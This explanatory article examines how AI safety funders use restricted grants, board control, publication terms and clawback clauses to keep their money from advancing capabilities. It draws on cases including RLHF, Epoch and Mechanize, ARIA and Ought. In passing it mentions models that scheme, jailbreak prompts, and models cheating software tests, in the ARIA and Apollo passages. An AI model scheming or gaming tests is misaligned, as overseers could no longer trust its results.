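# Grant conditions and governance mechanisms for keeping AI safety money out of capabilities work

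## Safety money, capabilities work and the ways one pays for the other

AI safety funders use legal and contractual tools to keep their money from also making AI more powerful. Some are terms in a grant agreement, such as a limit on how the recipient may spend the money or a right to take it back. Others give the funder, or someone the funder trusts, a say in how an organization runs, through a board seat, a charity that controls a company, or a trust that elects directors. Interest in these tools grew as OpenAI and Anthropic, which both began with safety as a stated aim, became leading AI developers. Donors and investors who cared about safety had funded part of both organizations' early growth.

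Safety work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Capabilities work is research and engineering that makes AI systems more powerful, whatever its effect on safety. A project can easily be both, because safety work is defined by its purpose and capabilities work by its effect. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) puts much of this overlap in a separate category called "alignment capabilities", which covers new training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless and that often have commercial value too.

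### One technique that was both

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on people's judgments of its behaviour. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. A person picks the better of two short clips of the system's behaviour. A second model learns from many such choices to predict what people would pick, and the system then trains to score well on those predictions. The safety argument was that nobody can write down everything they want from a machine, so it should learn this from people. The method was also cheap, since 5,000 labels took about five hours of human work, or roughly $36 at the US minimum wage.

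Five years later OpenAI's alignment team used the method on GPT-3, the company's large language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, most of which came from users of OpenAI's programming interface, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers. The contractors then ranked competing outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team tuned the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

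The resulting models, InstructGPT, were measurably safer. On tasks that required answers based only on a supplied text, their answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the contractors also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Getting a more useful product from a model a hundredth of the size is very valuable to a developer, and OpenAI used the same technique to train ChatGPT later that year.

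It is debatable whether InstructGPT was more powerful or only easier to use. Ouyang and colleagues found that the training made it worse on some public tests of language ability, though they could greatly reduce this loss by changing the training method. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that because users prefer smarter models, training on users' preferences over everyday tasks can amount to making models more intelligent in general. They call such side effects capabilities externalities and want safety researchers to measure and report them. Anthropic maintains that RLHF was safety research because later methods such as Constitutional AI, which relies less on human feedback, would have been impossible without it. These positions are compatible, since the work was a foundation for later safety methods and also made the product better.

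A funder might hope to sort proposals by measurement instead of argument. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried this with benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capabilities score per model, then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capabilities. For MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers match human preferences, the correlation was 78.7%, higher than the average correlation among the capabilities tests themselves (67.5%). For resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), the correlation was negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. Ren and colleagues conclude that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which areas of safety research are distinct from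 capabilities. They add that researchers applying for grants have a reason to present capabilities work as safety work.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes using this measure as a funding rule, so that a fund would pay only for projects whose correlation with capabilities stays below a set threshold. The rule would be hard to apply because a grantmaker has to decide before the results exist, whereas Ren and colleagues computed their correlations for tests, across many finished models. A funder looking at simulated robots in 2017, for example, had no results from which to compute a correlation.

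### Four routes from safety money to capabilities work

Choosing projects well is therefore hard, and it would not be enough. Safety money can end up paying for capabilities work in four ways.

Grant money is fungible when giving it for one purpose frees the recipient's other money for another. A grant for a safety team lets a developer spend its own money on computer chips if it would have paid for the team anyway, but frees no money if the team would not have existed without the grant. A funder can rarely check what the recipient would otherwise have done. With general support, a grant the recipient may spend on anything within its mission, the recipient can spend the grant itself on capabilities work if its mission includes that.

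Safety research can also advance capabilities through published methods, which any developer can apply. RLHF is the obvious example. Sometimes the research gives developers a reason to build larger models. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, an essay by a critic of the company, makes this point using the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and later Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a language model good enough for people to give it meaningful feedback about values. His teams helped to train GPT-2 and then GPT-3, which led researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta to press for large models of their own. The essay's author admits that it is not a balanced analysis, and according to Hao, OpenAI's leaders had other motives too, including raising the company's profile.

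Staff who change jobs or found companies take what they have learned with them. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. A smaller case is Epoch AI, which *Announcing Epoch* introduced as an organization to support AI strategy and improve forecasts, in close collaboration with the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In April 2025 one of its co-founders, Tamay Besiroglu, announced Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all human work, with two other Epoch researchers. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called him a traitor. That charge assumes he had once shared the critics' aims, and people who followed Epoch disagreed about whether he or his colleagues ever had. Staff also move toward safety work. Paul Christiano, one of the InstructGPT paper's authors, had left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center, a safety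 nonprofit, by the time the paper appeared.

An organization can also change its purpose once it needs large amounts of capital. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. In 2019 it announced that it would have to invest "billions of dollars in upcoming years" in computing and staff, and that it was creating OpenAI LP, a capped-profit company, which limits an investor's total return to a fixed multiple of the sum invested. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that autumn that it would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised. Fortune's *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised* (2019) compared this with the $4.6 billion a year that the charity United Way reported raising, and noted that Microsoft had already promised the new company $1 billion. By then the early donors' money had paid for the research team and reputation that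 made the company worth investing in. OpenAI could make this change without any donor agreeing to a new use of unspent funds.

### Whether to fund frontier developers at all

Funders who care about safety disagree about whether to give any kind of support to frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models.

The case in favour starts from the claim that safety research needs frontier models. Anthropic argues that the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how a method holds up as models grow. It adds that if large models are very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models. The company concedes that this forces "a difficult trade-off", because research with a safety motive may speed up the arrival of dangerous technology.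 A second argument is that the leading companies will go ahead anyway, so it is better to have cautious people inside them. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which came with a board seat, rested largely on that argument.

Opponents answer that any such support makes the danger arrive sooner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when developers race, less time passes between one level of capability and the next, so researchers get less safety work done at each level. It also argues that competition draws people away from safety and towards capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that many neglected safety problems can be studied without advancing capabilities. Safety researchers can leave capabilities to the rest of the field and study the better models when they arrive. They also doubt that a well-meaning organization could reliably keep a large lead over everyone else.

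Much of this depends on what would have happened otherwise. If rivals would have built the same systems at about the same time, a safety-minded developer speeds up development very little and gains access to the models that matter. Defenders of the early RLHF work argue roughly this, saying that someone was bound to do it and that simpler methods would have brought much of the same benefit. The critical essay on Anthropic replies that Google's leaders held back from spending heavily on large language models until ChatGPT alarmed them, and it guesses that OpenAI brought such a product forward by at least a few years. The point about Google is evidence that the timing was not fixed, but the figure of a few years is, as the author says, only a guess, and it can't be tested.

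A funder who doesn't support frontier developers avoids paying for their chips through fungibility, but still faces risks from published results, departing staff and grantees that change course. Those who do support the developers face all of these risks inside organizations with strong commercial reasons to grow, and depend much more on the legal tools.

### Grants, shares, votes and duties

A grant is money that the recipient does not have to pay back. The funder gets no ownership in return and has only the rights that the grant agreement and general law provide. An investor usually buys shares in a company and keeps the rights attached to them for as long as they hold the shares.

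A charity has a purpose but no owners. In the United States it is usually a nonprofit corporation exempt from federal income tax. It may charge for services, pay salaries and end the year with a surplus, but it may not distribute profits to the people who control it, a rule that lawyers and economists call the nondistribution constraint. This rule reassures donors, but it also means that a charity cannot sell shares in itself. A charity that wants investors' money has to raise it through a company, which the charity may own or control, as OpenAI did in 2019.

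A board of directors governs both charities and companies. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Directors owe a duty of care, which means informing themselves and paying attention, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the organization's interests ahead of their own. A charity's directors owe loyalty to its charitable purpose, while an ordinary company's directors owe it to the company and its shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, must balance shareholders' returns against that purpose and the interests of those the company affects. If a funder has the right to name a director, that director still owes these duties to the organization and does not take orders from the funder.

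An ordinary share carries a right to money (dividends, and part of the proceeds if someone buys the company) and a right to vote, mainly to elect directors. A company's charter, its founding legal document, can separate the two, so an investor may be entitled to a large part of the profits but have no say over the board. Conversely, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds stock that lets it elect directors but pays it nothing. When journalists write that an investor "owns" some percentage of an AI company, they are usually describing the right to money, which may reveal little about control.

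### Four questions to ask of any tool

Commercial pressure tests a grant restriction and a trust's right to elect directors in much the same way, so the same questions apply to both.

1. **What does it bind?** A condition may cover one sum of money, one organization, or that organization and its successors. A rule about spending leaves employees free to resign and start a company.
2. **Who can see a breach?** Grant reports come from the recipient. Board members see more, but confidentiality may stop them from telling the funder.
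3. **Who can enforce it?** Enforcement in court requires standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. In the United States a state's attorney general usually has standing to defend a charity's purpose, while a donor often has none. Outside court, enforcement may mean a vote to remove directors or a refusal to pay the next instalment.
4. **Who can amend it?** In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, the board ordinarily proposes a change to the charter and a majority of the voting shares approves it. A company can usually rewrite a policy that it adopted on its own without asking anyone.

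Different people often hold the powers to see a breach of a rule, enforce the rule and amend it. An engineer may know that a safety team's computers are running a commercial project but have no standing to sue over it, while the attorney general who could sue may never hear of it. If the people a rule restrains can also amend it, they may be able to change the rule instead of breaking it.

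## Restricted grants and conditions on results and staff

A restricted grant may be spent only on a purpose named in the agreement. Charitable funders have long used such grants, which are the most direct way to tell a recipient not to spend safety money on capabilities work. They work best when the recipient does only safety research. An AI developer has other money that the agreement doesn't cover, and staff at any recipient can leave with what they have learned.

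### The parts of a restricted grant

The purpose clause matters most. If it reads "research on advanced AI", a laboratory could train a larger model without breaking it. A clause that limits the grant to research on detecting deception in models that are already public allows much less capabilities work. However, the recipient of such a narrow grant needs the funder's consent each time the research changes direction.

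The grant budget divides the money among salaries, equipment and overheads. Computing is the hardest item to police in AI, because the chips that run a safety experiment can also train a product. A funder can ask for a log of what ran on the machines, or pay for a separate cloud account that only the safety team can use.

A funder that pays in instalments can withhold money without filing a lawsuit. *Private Foundation Grantmaking* (Chaney and Tsadick, 2025) includes a sample letter in which the funder pays even a general support grant in three instalments, and only after the recipient has accepted the terms. After the last instalment, the funder has to rely on goodwill, the prospect of another grant, or its legal rights.

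According to the Mott Foundation's *Reports FAQs*, recipients of general support report on their main activities and send the organization's financial statements, while recipients of project support report on what the money achieved and compare their spending with the approved budget. A funder who restricts a grant may therefore learn more about the project but less about the rest of the organization, which is a drawback if the funder is worried about what the organization does with its other money.

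An audit clause lets the funder inspect the recipient's accounts. An auditor can match invoices and timesheets to the budget, but can't tell whether an idea from the safety team ended up in a product. If something has gone wrong, the usual remedies are to stop paying, end the grant, or ask for money back under a clawback clause. Restricted agreements often set an end date, after which the recipient must return any money it hasn't spent or formally committed.

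General support comes without most of these conditions. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* describes a grant of $3.75 million over three years to a nonprofit that studies AI safety, meant to cover about half of its annual budget. Open Philanthropy said that it was still sceptical of the value of the institute's research, although a strong outside review of one result had made it more hopeful. It let the institute choose its own research rather than funding only the line of work that the reviewer praised, and the institute planned to spend the money mostly on salaries. Because the institute had no commercial product, the main risk was that its research would have little value.

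### What US law adds

State law governs restricted gifts to charities. A charity that accepts money for a stated purpose generally has to use it for that purpose, and cannot drop the restriction just because its plans have changed. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, which lets the donor release a restriction in writing. Without the donor's consent, the charity usually has to ask a court to change or remove it, with a narrow exception for small, old funds. If the recipient is a company, the funder depends mainly on the contract.

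Federal tax law places extra duties on private foundations, which are charities typically funded by one family or company, while public charities typically draw on many donors. When a private foundation makes a grant to an organization that is not a public charity, it generally owes what the tax code calls expenditure responsibility. The IRS's guidance *IRC Section 4945(h)* lists the usual triggers: a grant to another private foundation, to an exempt organization that is not a charity, or to an organization with no exemption, such as a commercial AI laboratory. The IRS counts loans and program-related investments (investments made mainly for a charitable purpose) as grants here, so a foundation can't avoid the rule by lending the money or buying shares for such a purpose.

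The foundation must make sure that the recipient spends the grant only on its stated purpose, get full reports on the spending, and report the grant in detail to the IRS. Before paying, it must look into the recipient's history and managers thoroughly enough to satisfy a reasonable person. An officer of the recipient must then sign a commitment to repay anything spent on other purposes, report every year, keep records, open its books at reasonable times, and keep the money out of lobbying and elections. The foundation must state in its tax return whether, as far as it knows, the recipient diverted any of the money.

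If the foundation fails to meet any of these duties, the whole grant becomes a taxable expenditure. The foundation then owes a tax of 20% of the amount, and a further 100% if it does not correct the failure in time. The IRS gives two examples of strict enforcement. In *Mannheimer Charitable Trust v. Commissioner*, the Tax Court found that a foundation had not met its duties because its paperwork lacked the required commitments. In a 1977 ruling, a foundation that left a grant off its return still owed the tax, even though it added the grant after the due date.

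These rules give a foundation a strong reason to write careful agreements and read the reports, but they do little to separate safety from capabilities. The recipient must use the money for the stated purpose, and that purpose must be charitable, scientific or educational. Capabilities research can be scientific, so unless the purpose clause rules it out, a foundation could pay to train a more powerful model and meet every requirement. The rules also cover only the grant, not the recipient's other money that the grant frees up. And they don't apply to a donor who pays personally or through an ordinary company.

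### A worked example of fungibility

Suppose a laboratory has $10 million of its own and plans to spend $4 million on safety work and $6 million on capabilities work. A funder gives it $3 million restricted to safety. The laboratory spends the whole grant on its safety team and pays the remaining $1 million of the team's costs itself. The team is no larger than planned, but the laboratory has $9 million left for capabilities work. An audit of the grant would not detect this shift, because every payment from the grant went to safety work.

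| Case | Laboratory's own money on safety | Grant money on safety | Total safety | Capabilities |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No grant | $4M | $0 | $4M | $6M |
| Grant replaces the laboratory's own spending | $1M | $3M | $4M | $9M |
| Clause holds the laboratory's own safety spending at $4M | $4M | $3M | $7M | $6M |
| Grant goes to an independent safety organization and the laboratory changes nothing | $4M | $3M | $7M | $6M |
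| Grant goes to a new entity that takes over the laboratory's safety team | $1M | $3M | $4M | $9M |

If the laboratory puts all the money it saves into capabilities, a grant of *G* raises capabilities spending by *f* × *G* and safety spending by (1 − *f*) × *G*, where *f* is the share of the grant that replaces money the laboratory would have spent on safety anyway. Because the laboratory was only going to spend $4 million on safety, a grant of any size can free at most $4 million.

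A clause that requires the laboratory to keep spending $4 million of its own on safety reduces *f* to zero in this example. American education law has long similarly required certain federal grants to supplement state and district spending on schools rather than replace it. In an AI laboratory, the hard part is choosing the baseline. If the laboratory had privately planned to raise its safety spending to $6 million next year, out of the same $10 million, it would have had $4 million left for capabilities. With the grant, it can comply with the clause by spending $4 million of its own and $3 million of the funder's on safety, which leaves $6 million for capabilities. Compared with the private plan, the grant has then added $1 million of safety work and $2 million of capabilities work.

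The laboratory can also meet the clause by reclassifying other work as safety. If it moves $1 million of product tuning into the safety budget, perhaps because the tuning makes the model more honest as well as more useful, it can cut $1 million of other safety work and still report $4 million. To detect this, the funder needs an agreement that defines safety work and access to the whole budget. A laboratory might reasonably refuse to disclose all its accounts for a grant worth less than a third of its budget. The largest developers spend billions of dollars a year, and nobody could find the effect of $3 million in their accounts.

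The funder could instead pay a separate legal entity that does only safety work, with its own board, staff and bank account. The entity has no capabilities budget, so the grant cannot free money for capabilities work inside it. If the entity is independent and the laboratory keeps its own team, total safety spending rises to $7 million. But if the laboratory sets up the entity and moves its existing team there, it can contribute $1 million instead of $4 million and keep the difference. A separate entity makes the accounts easier to read, but to prevent this substitution the funder also needs a promise from the laboratory about how much it will contribute.

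### What safety funders publish about their terms

The main AI safety funders do not appear to publish their standard grant agreements, so it is hard to tell how often they use such clauses. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025) publishes the most about its process. It aims to check in with grantees about every six months, by call, online form or email. By default it asks for no formal written reports, but the grant agreement will specify any report that the law requires from the grantee. This light oversight saves researchers time and relies heavily on trust.

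Funders exercise more of their control before the award. Coefficient Giving's staff sometimes ask an applicant to narrow a proposal, or to add money for another hire, before they approve it. Coefficient Giving then checks for legal restrictions on the money and formally recommends the grant to one of its outside funding partners. The partner that pays may therefore hold the legal rights against the grantee, while the staff who know the project work at Coefficient Giving. In a call for AI governance proposals, Coefficient Giving also excludes some subjects, including work unlikely to bear much on catastrophic risks from AI. These exclusions limit who gets money, but they bind a grantee after the award only if the grant agreement repeats them.

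The Long-Term Future Fund makes many small grants to individual researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds for donors who include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Both publish lists of grants with short descriptions, and many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants are for general support. Outsiders cannot tell whether either fund, or Coefficient Giving, has ever required a recipient to maintain its own safety spending.

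### Conditions on publication and licensing

A funder may care more about what the research produces than about how the recipient spends the money, since a project can stay within its budget and still publish a method like RLHF.

Ordinary philanthropic terms encourage openness. The Gates Foundation's *Sample Terms and Conditions* allows a grantee to delay publication for a reasonable period, but only to seek a patent. A safety funder who wants the option of withholding a result needs nearly opposite terms. The agreement would give a reviewer a draft some weeks before publication, list the grounds for an objection, and specify whether the reviewer can forbid publication, delay it, or only advise.

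Reviewing results before publication and limiting what researchers can publish both have drawbacks. Safety methods protect people only if developers use them, and developers mostly learn of them from published work. If the reviewer works for the funder, researchers may fear that the funder will suppress results it doesn't like. Under US export controls, research that its authors are free to publish is largely exempt from licensing. A university that accepts limits on publication can lose this exemption, which gives it a further reason to refuse them. Reviewers would also have to predict which results will matter, as grantmakers do when they choose projects.

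The agreement can also limit licensing, by forbidding the recipient to give one company exclusive rights or by requiring the funder's consent before a frontier developer gets a licence. These limits cover code, data, model weights and patented inventions, but not an idea that a reader can reproduce from a paper. They also have to outlast the grant, because a result may take years to become valuable. The Gates Foundation can ask grantees for yearly reports on intellectual property until five years after the agreement ends. Such reports at least let the funder see who has the rights, but a recipient that has dissolved or sold its assets may have nobody left to write them.

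### ARIA's £18 million award

The most detailed public example of conditions set before an award comes from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder that Parliament created. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. Part of the plan was capabilities work. A team would adapt a frontier model and use it, inside a secure facility, to design controls for systems such as energy networks, with a proof that each design met a safety specification.

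ARIA planned to give £18 million for this machine learning work to a single nonprofit. In an early notice, ARIA made the money conditional on strong governance as well as technical ability. The first full call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), explains that if the research succeeded, other people could use the results to cause harm. The recipient would therefore need a process for reviewing every decision to publish, license the technology commercially, or release model weights. The agency set aside £1 million to support up to five teams for three and a half months while they prepared full proposals, and reserved the right to fund none of those proposals.

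The second call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), came out in June 2025. It barred for-profit companies, and universities as direct hosts, because the agency did not expect them to meet its governance and security standards. The winner would need world-class cybersecurity and a board whose sole mission was to keep decisions about the technology in the service of humanity. Other funders would also have to commit at least £3.6 million, a fifth of the award. Applicants could write up to 40 pages on how they would run the organization and up to 10 on the research.

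Some of the questions dealt directly with mission drift. Applicants had to explain how their legal form would stop future profits from compromising the mission, and how they would make features such as nonprofit status as hard to change as possible. They also had to say how they would keep the intellectual property from leaving through a restructuring, a spin-off or an exclusive licence. ARIA said it did not know what governance structure would be best and left applicants to propose one. It also allowed AI companies to set up affiliated nonprofits for the purpose. These needed separate boards and legal structures but could take money from the parent company and sign licensing agreements with it, so the final contract would have had to settle what the company could get in return.

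ARIA never made the award, so nobody signed that contract. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, said that ARIA had stopped the selection close to the application deadline. He said that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought that many of the capabilities the programme needed would arrive soon without a dedicated team, and that he would more likely than not have chosen nobody. The programme's current page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists the whole area as cancelled.

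Dalrymple did not blame the governance conditions, and no recipient ever operated under them, so the case cannot show whether they would have survived commercial pressure. It does show that withdrawing before an award costs a funder little. ARIA had spent at most the £1 million for planning and did not have to recover £18 million from an organization that was already employing people. The caution also took time. Six months passed between the first call and the final deadline, and the field changed enough in that time to undercut the reason for the award.

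The agency moved its effort to another part of the programme, a toolkit for writing and checking mathematical proofs about software and other systems. The original plan already made this toolkit open source, but ARIA has changed how it expects frontier developers to use it. Dalrymple said that they could train models on its tasks to improve their formal reasoning, and that a proof checker is harder for a model to cheat than ordinary software tests. He called this a win for both sides, since better provers would make the tools more useful. He may be right, but the toolkit contributes to capabilities, and anyone can use it without the release reviews that ARIA had planned for the machine learning work. The agency has also dropped its bar on companies for its newest call, which opened in September 2026 and welcomes proposals from industry.

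### Staff who leave: Epoch AI and Mechanize

Conditions on results do not restrict staff who leave. Three researchers left Epoch AI in April 2025 to found Mechanize, and they did not need a licence or a transfer of grant money to do so. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said that the company would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to teach AI systems to do whole jobs. They estimated that workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year, and said they wanted to bring about full automation "as soon as possible". Their investors included Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison and former GitHub head Nat Friedman.

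Critics objected that safety money had paid the salaries of Mechanize's founders while they developed the expertise behind the company. There is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of Epoch, gave anything to Mechanize or knew of the plan when it made its grants. One commenter added that in early 2023 Epoch had been raising money to last until September 2025, so donors may have been paying for work by people whose views had changed since the donations.

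Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, replied that he had helped start the organization to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He said that Epoch's staff held a range of views and that he tried to make its work useful to people who disagreed with him. The founders of Mechanize defended the company by arguing that automation would create vast abundance. One of their investors said that people oversimplified the distinction between capabilities and alignment, and that he worried more about the large laboratories' plans for superhuman researchers than about economically useful AI.

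Several defenders of the founders pointed out that the founders had publicly disputed the usual arguments about AI risk for some time, and that nobody had identified a promise they had broken. This seems to me the strongest reply if the complaint is about betrayal.

It does not address the complaint about the effects of safety funding, because such funding can help train the founders of a capabilities company even if everyone involved is honest.

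A restricted grant would have changed little. Epoch can meet the terms of a grant for a report by delivering the report, and a purpose clause does not control how developers use the results. Open Philanthropy's grants list includes $70,000 to Epoch for improvements to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, which Epoch had developed with money from OpenAI. Better tests help forecasters see how fast AI is improving. Critics argue that they also give developers a target to train towards, so a grant restricted to improving the benchmark would fund both uses.

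Funders can try to set conditions on staff. American federal research grants generally require the agency's approval when a key researcher leaves a project, and a private funder could stop paying if a named person leaves. This protects the unspent money but doesn't prevent the person from leaving. A ban on founding a capabilities company would go further, but California, where many AI companies have their offices, voids almost all agreements that stop former employees from competing. An employer can still protect its trade secrets and keep the rights to code and data that staff produced at work, but former staff can use their skills elsewhere.

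A funder could also ask grantees to hire only people who share its concern about AI risk. For a forecasting group, this would do more harm than good, because forecasts are more believable when people who disagree have worked on them.

### Grantees that become companies

Sometimes a project moves out of the nonprofit that ran it. Ought, a research nonprofit funded partly by Open Philanthropy, looked for ways to use machine learning to support good reasoning. Its main product was Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find papers and extract information from them. In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had sold its intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, also called Elicit, and that most of its staff had moved there.

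A charity can't simply give its assets to a company that its former staff will run, so Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, three directors with no conflict of interest in the new company, decided on the sale. They consulted nonprofit lawyers and got an independent valuation of the intellectual property. The sale left Ought with a stake in Elicit. The board said that the company could raise money and grow in ways that would serve Ought's mission, and that the value of the stake also made the decision financially prudent for Ought. It did not announce the price or the size of the stake.

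Elicit had raised $9 million in its first funding round and reported more than 200,000 users a month, including researchers at OpenAI. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years, but might resume work if Elicit returned profits. The charity therefore kept some of the financial value of what its donors had funded, while Elicit's directors gained control over how to use what those donors had funded.

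Anyone who had funded Ought purely to reduce risk from AI might object to the conversion, but capabilities work was consistent with Ought's mission both before and after the sale. Ought wanted progress in machine learning to help people answer hard questions, and its board thought it might be important to keep this ability as advanced as technically possible. A purpose clause in an earlier grant would have stopped applying once the money was spent. To affect the sale, a funder would have needed a right to approve transfers of the intellectual property, or licence terms that any buyer had to accept. ARIA asked applicants for this kind of protection in its question about spin-offs.

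More safety organizations have since made the same move. Apollo Research (2026), which tests frontier models for dangerous behaviour such as scheming, announced in January 2026 that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation. The sponsor was a charity that had received and managed grants on Apollo's behalf. Apollo gave growing market demand for its research and testing as one reason for the change, and planned a separate team to build safety products, starting with tools for monitoring AI agents.

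Luthien, a smaller safety nonprofit that converted around the same time, describes Apollo's handling of the change as a model. By its account, Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property, paid the nonprofit a fair market price, and had told funders since 2023 that it might become a company. Such early warning lets a funder ask for terms on transfers while it still has money to offer.

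Luthien's case differed in that its founders had assigned their intellectual property directly to the new company, so Luthien said it had nothing to transfer from the nonprofit. Whether a charity gets paid when a project leaves can thus depend on an assignment form that a funder may never have read. Luthien also said it had contacted all the nonprofit's supporters and dealt with existing grants case by case, but it did not give the terms. It wanted to convert partly because the startup programme it had joined accepts only for-profit companies, and partly because grants move more slowly than the market for AI coding tools.

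## Clawback clauses and who can enforce a gift

A clawback clause lets a funder recover money if the recipient breaks a condition. Enforcing it may require going to court, where donors to charities have a weaker position than many of them expect. The main test so far is Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a federal judge dismissed in May 2026. Musk had given about $38 million without a written contract.

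### How a clawback works

A clawback clause's trigger is the event that lets the funder ask for its money back. "Abandoning the safety mission" is a poor trigger, because the two sides can argue for years about what the mission was. A better trigger is the transfer of most of the recipient's staff or intellectual property to a company that can pay profits to investors, since a court can check whether that happened.

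The funder then sends a written notice describing the breach, and the recipient has a period, often 30 or 60 days, to cure it (put it right). A recipient that spent grant money on the wrong project can cure the breach by repaying the money from other funds. A recipient that published a dangerous method cannot undo the publication, so the agreement should let the funder act at once on that kind of breach.

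The agreement also has to specify how much the funder can recover, which could be only the unspent money, only the misspent money, or the whole grant with interest. Expenditure responsibility requires the recipient to promise repayment only of misspent money. American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum meant to punish a breach rather than estimate the loss, so a funder can't demand a hundred times the grant. If the recipient has spent everything and has no other assets, the funder may win in court and collect nothing.

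Cancelling unpaid instalments is the easiest form of clawback, because the funder still has the money. In a reversion, the gift returns to the donor. An individual donor can lose the tax deduction this way, because US rules allow it only if the chance of the money coming back is negligible.

A gift over sends the money to another charity if the first one fails to meet the conditions. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's case, describes an example in her January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). A foundation endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, to support basic research. If the university failed to meet the conditions, the money would go to another California medical school. The university took the gift but didn't hire anyone qualified, and in 2005 a state appeal court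 let the foundation sue. A gift over also gives the second charity a financial reason to watch the first, if someone tells it about the clause.

No AI safety funder is widely known to have used a clawback clause against a grantee. This is weak evidence about how often funders have such clauses, since the two sides could settle a dispute privately.

### Recoveries after the collapse of FTX

Many people in AI safety associate the word "clawback" with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a large donor to the field. The people running the bankrupt company then tried to recover money, including FTX's gifts to charities, for its customers and other creditors.

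Those claims came from insolvency law and did not depend on a recipient breaking a grant condition. A bankruptcy trustee, or new management with the same powers, can try to cancel payments the company made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy, and state law often covers earlier payments too. To cancel a gift, it may be enough to show that the company was insolvent and got nothing of comparable value in return. Recipients who give value in good faith have a defence, but a charity has usually given its donor nothing in exchange.

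Effective Ventures, a group of charities whose projects included the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, the amount it had received from FTX in 2022. FTX's lawyers also sought information about $6.5 million that the company had paid to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

A grantee can therefore follow every term of its agreement and still have to return the grant, which goes to the donor's creditors regardless of what the donor wanted. No wording in a grant agreement fully protects the grantee, but the grantee can check where a donor's money comes from and hold some of it in reserve. For a safety funder, the FTX recoveries are not evidence that contractual clawbacks work.

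### Whether the threat of repayment deters

A hypothetical laboratory has accepted $10 million on condition that it remains a nonprofit, and an investor now offers it $1 billion if it becomes a company. The laboratory's expected cost of breaching the condition is *p* × *q* × *C*, where *p* is the chance that the funder detects the breach, *q* is the chance that the funder then wins, and *C* is the sum it can recover. The odds below are illustrative.

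| Chance of detection | Chance of winning | Expected repayment | Share of the $1B investment |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 100% | $10M | 1% |
| 50% | 40% | $2M | 0.2% |
| 20% | 25% | $0.5M | 0.05% |

The comparison overstates the temptation somewhat, because the investor gets shares in return for the $1 billion. Suppose the deal is worth $50 million to the laboratory after allowing for those shares. At the middle row's odds, the clawback would have to be $250 million, or 25 times the grant, to make the breach unprofitable. The investor could also offer to cover the repayment as part of the deal.

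A conversion on this scale is hard to hide, so the chance of detection may be close to 100%. Even then, the expected repayment is at most $10 million. The clause would work better against a smaller breach, such as moving one researcher to a product team, where the gain is small compared with the grant. However, the funder is much less likely to notice a breach of that size.

A written condition can have more effect through the investor's lawyers. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, the nonprofit and its new company both stated in the contracts that the deal would not breach any obligation to a third party. If a donor had held a signed agreement forbidding the deal, OpenAI could not have truthfully said this without first dealing with the donor. A right to block a transaction is also worth more when the transaction is larger, while the right to a refund stays at $10 million.

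### Who may sue over a gift

A donor who has given money away no longer owns it, and the people a charity serves are usually too many and too vaguely defined to sue. American law has therefore traditionally left enforcement to the state attorney general. This protects charities from lawsuits by anyone who dislikes their decisions, but an attorney general may lack the staff or the will to pursue a case. Current directors can often sue too, so a donor with a board seat can have standing as a director, but usually has to sue before leaving the board.

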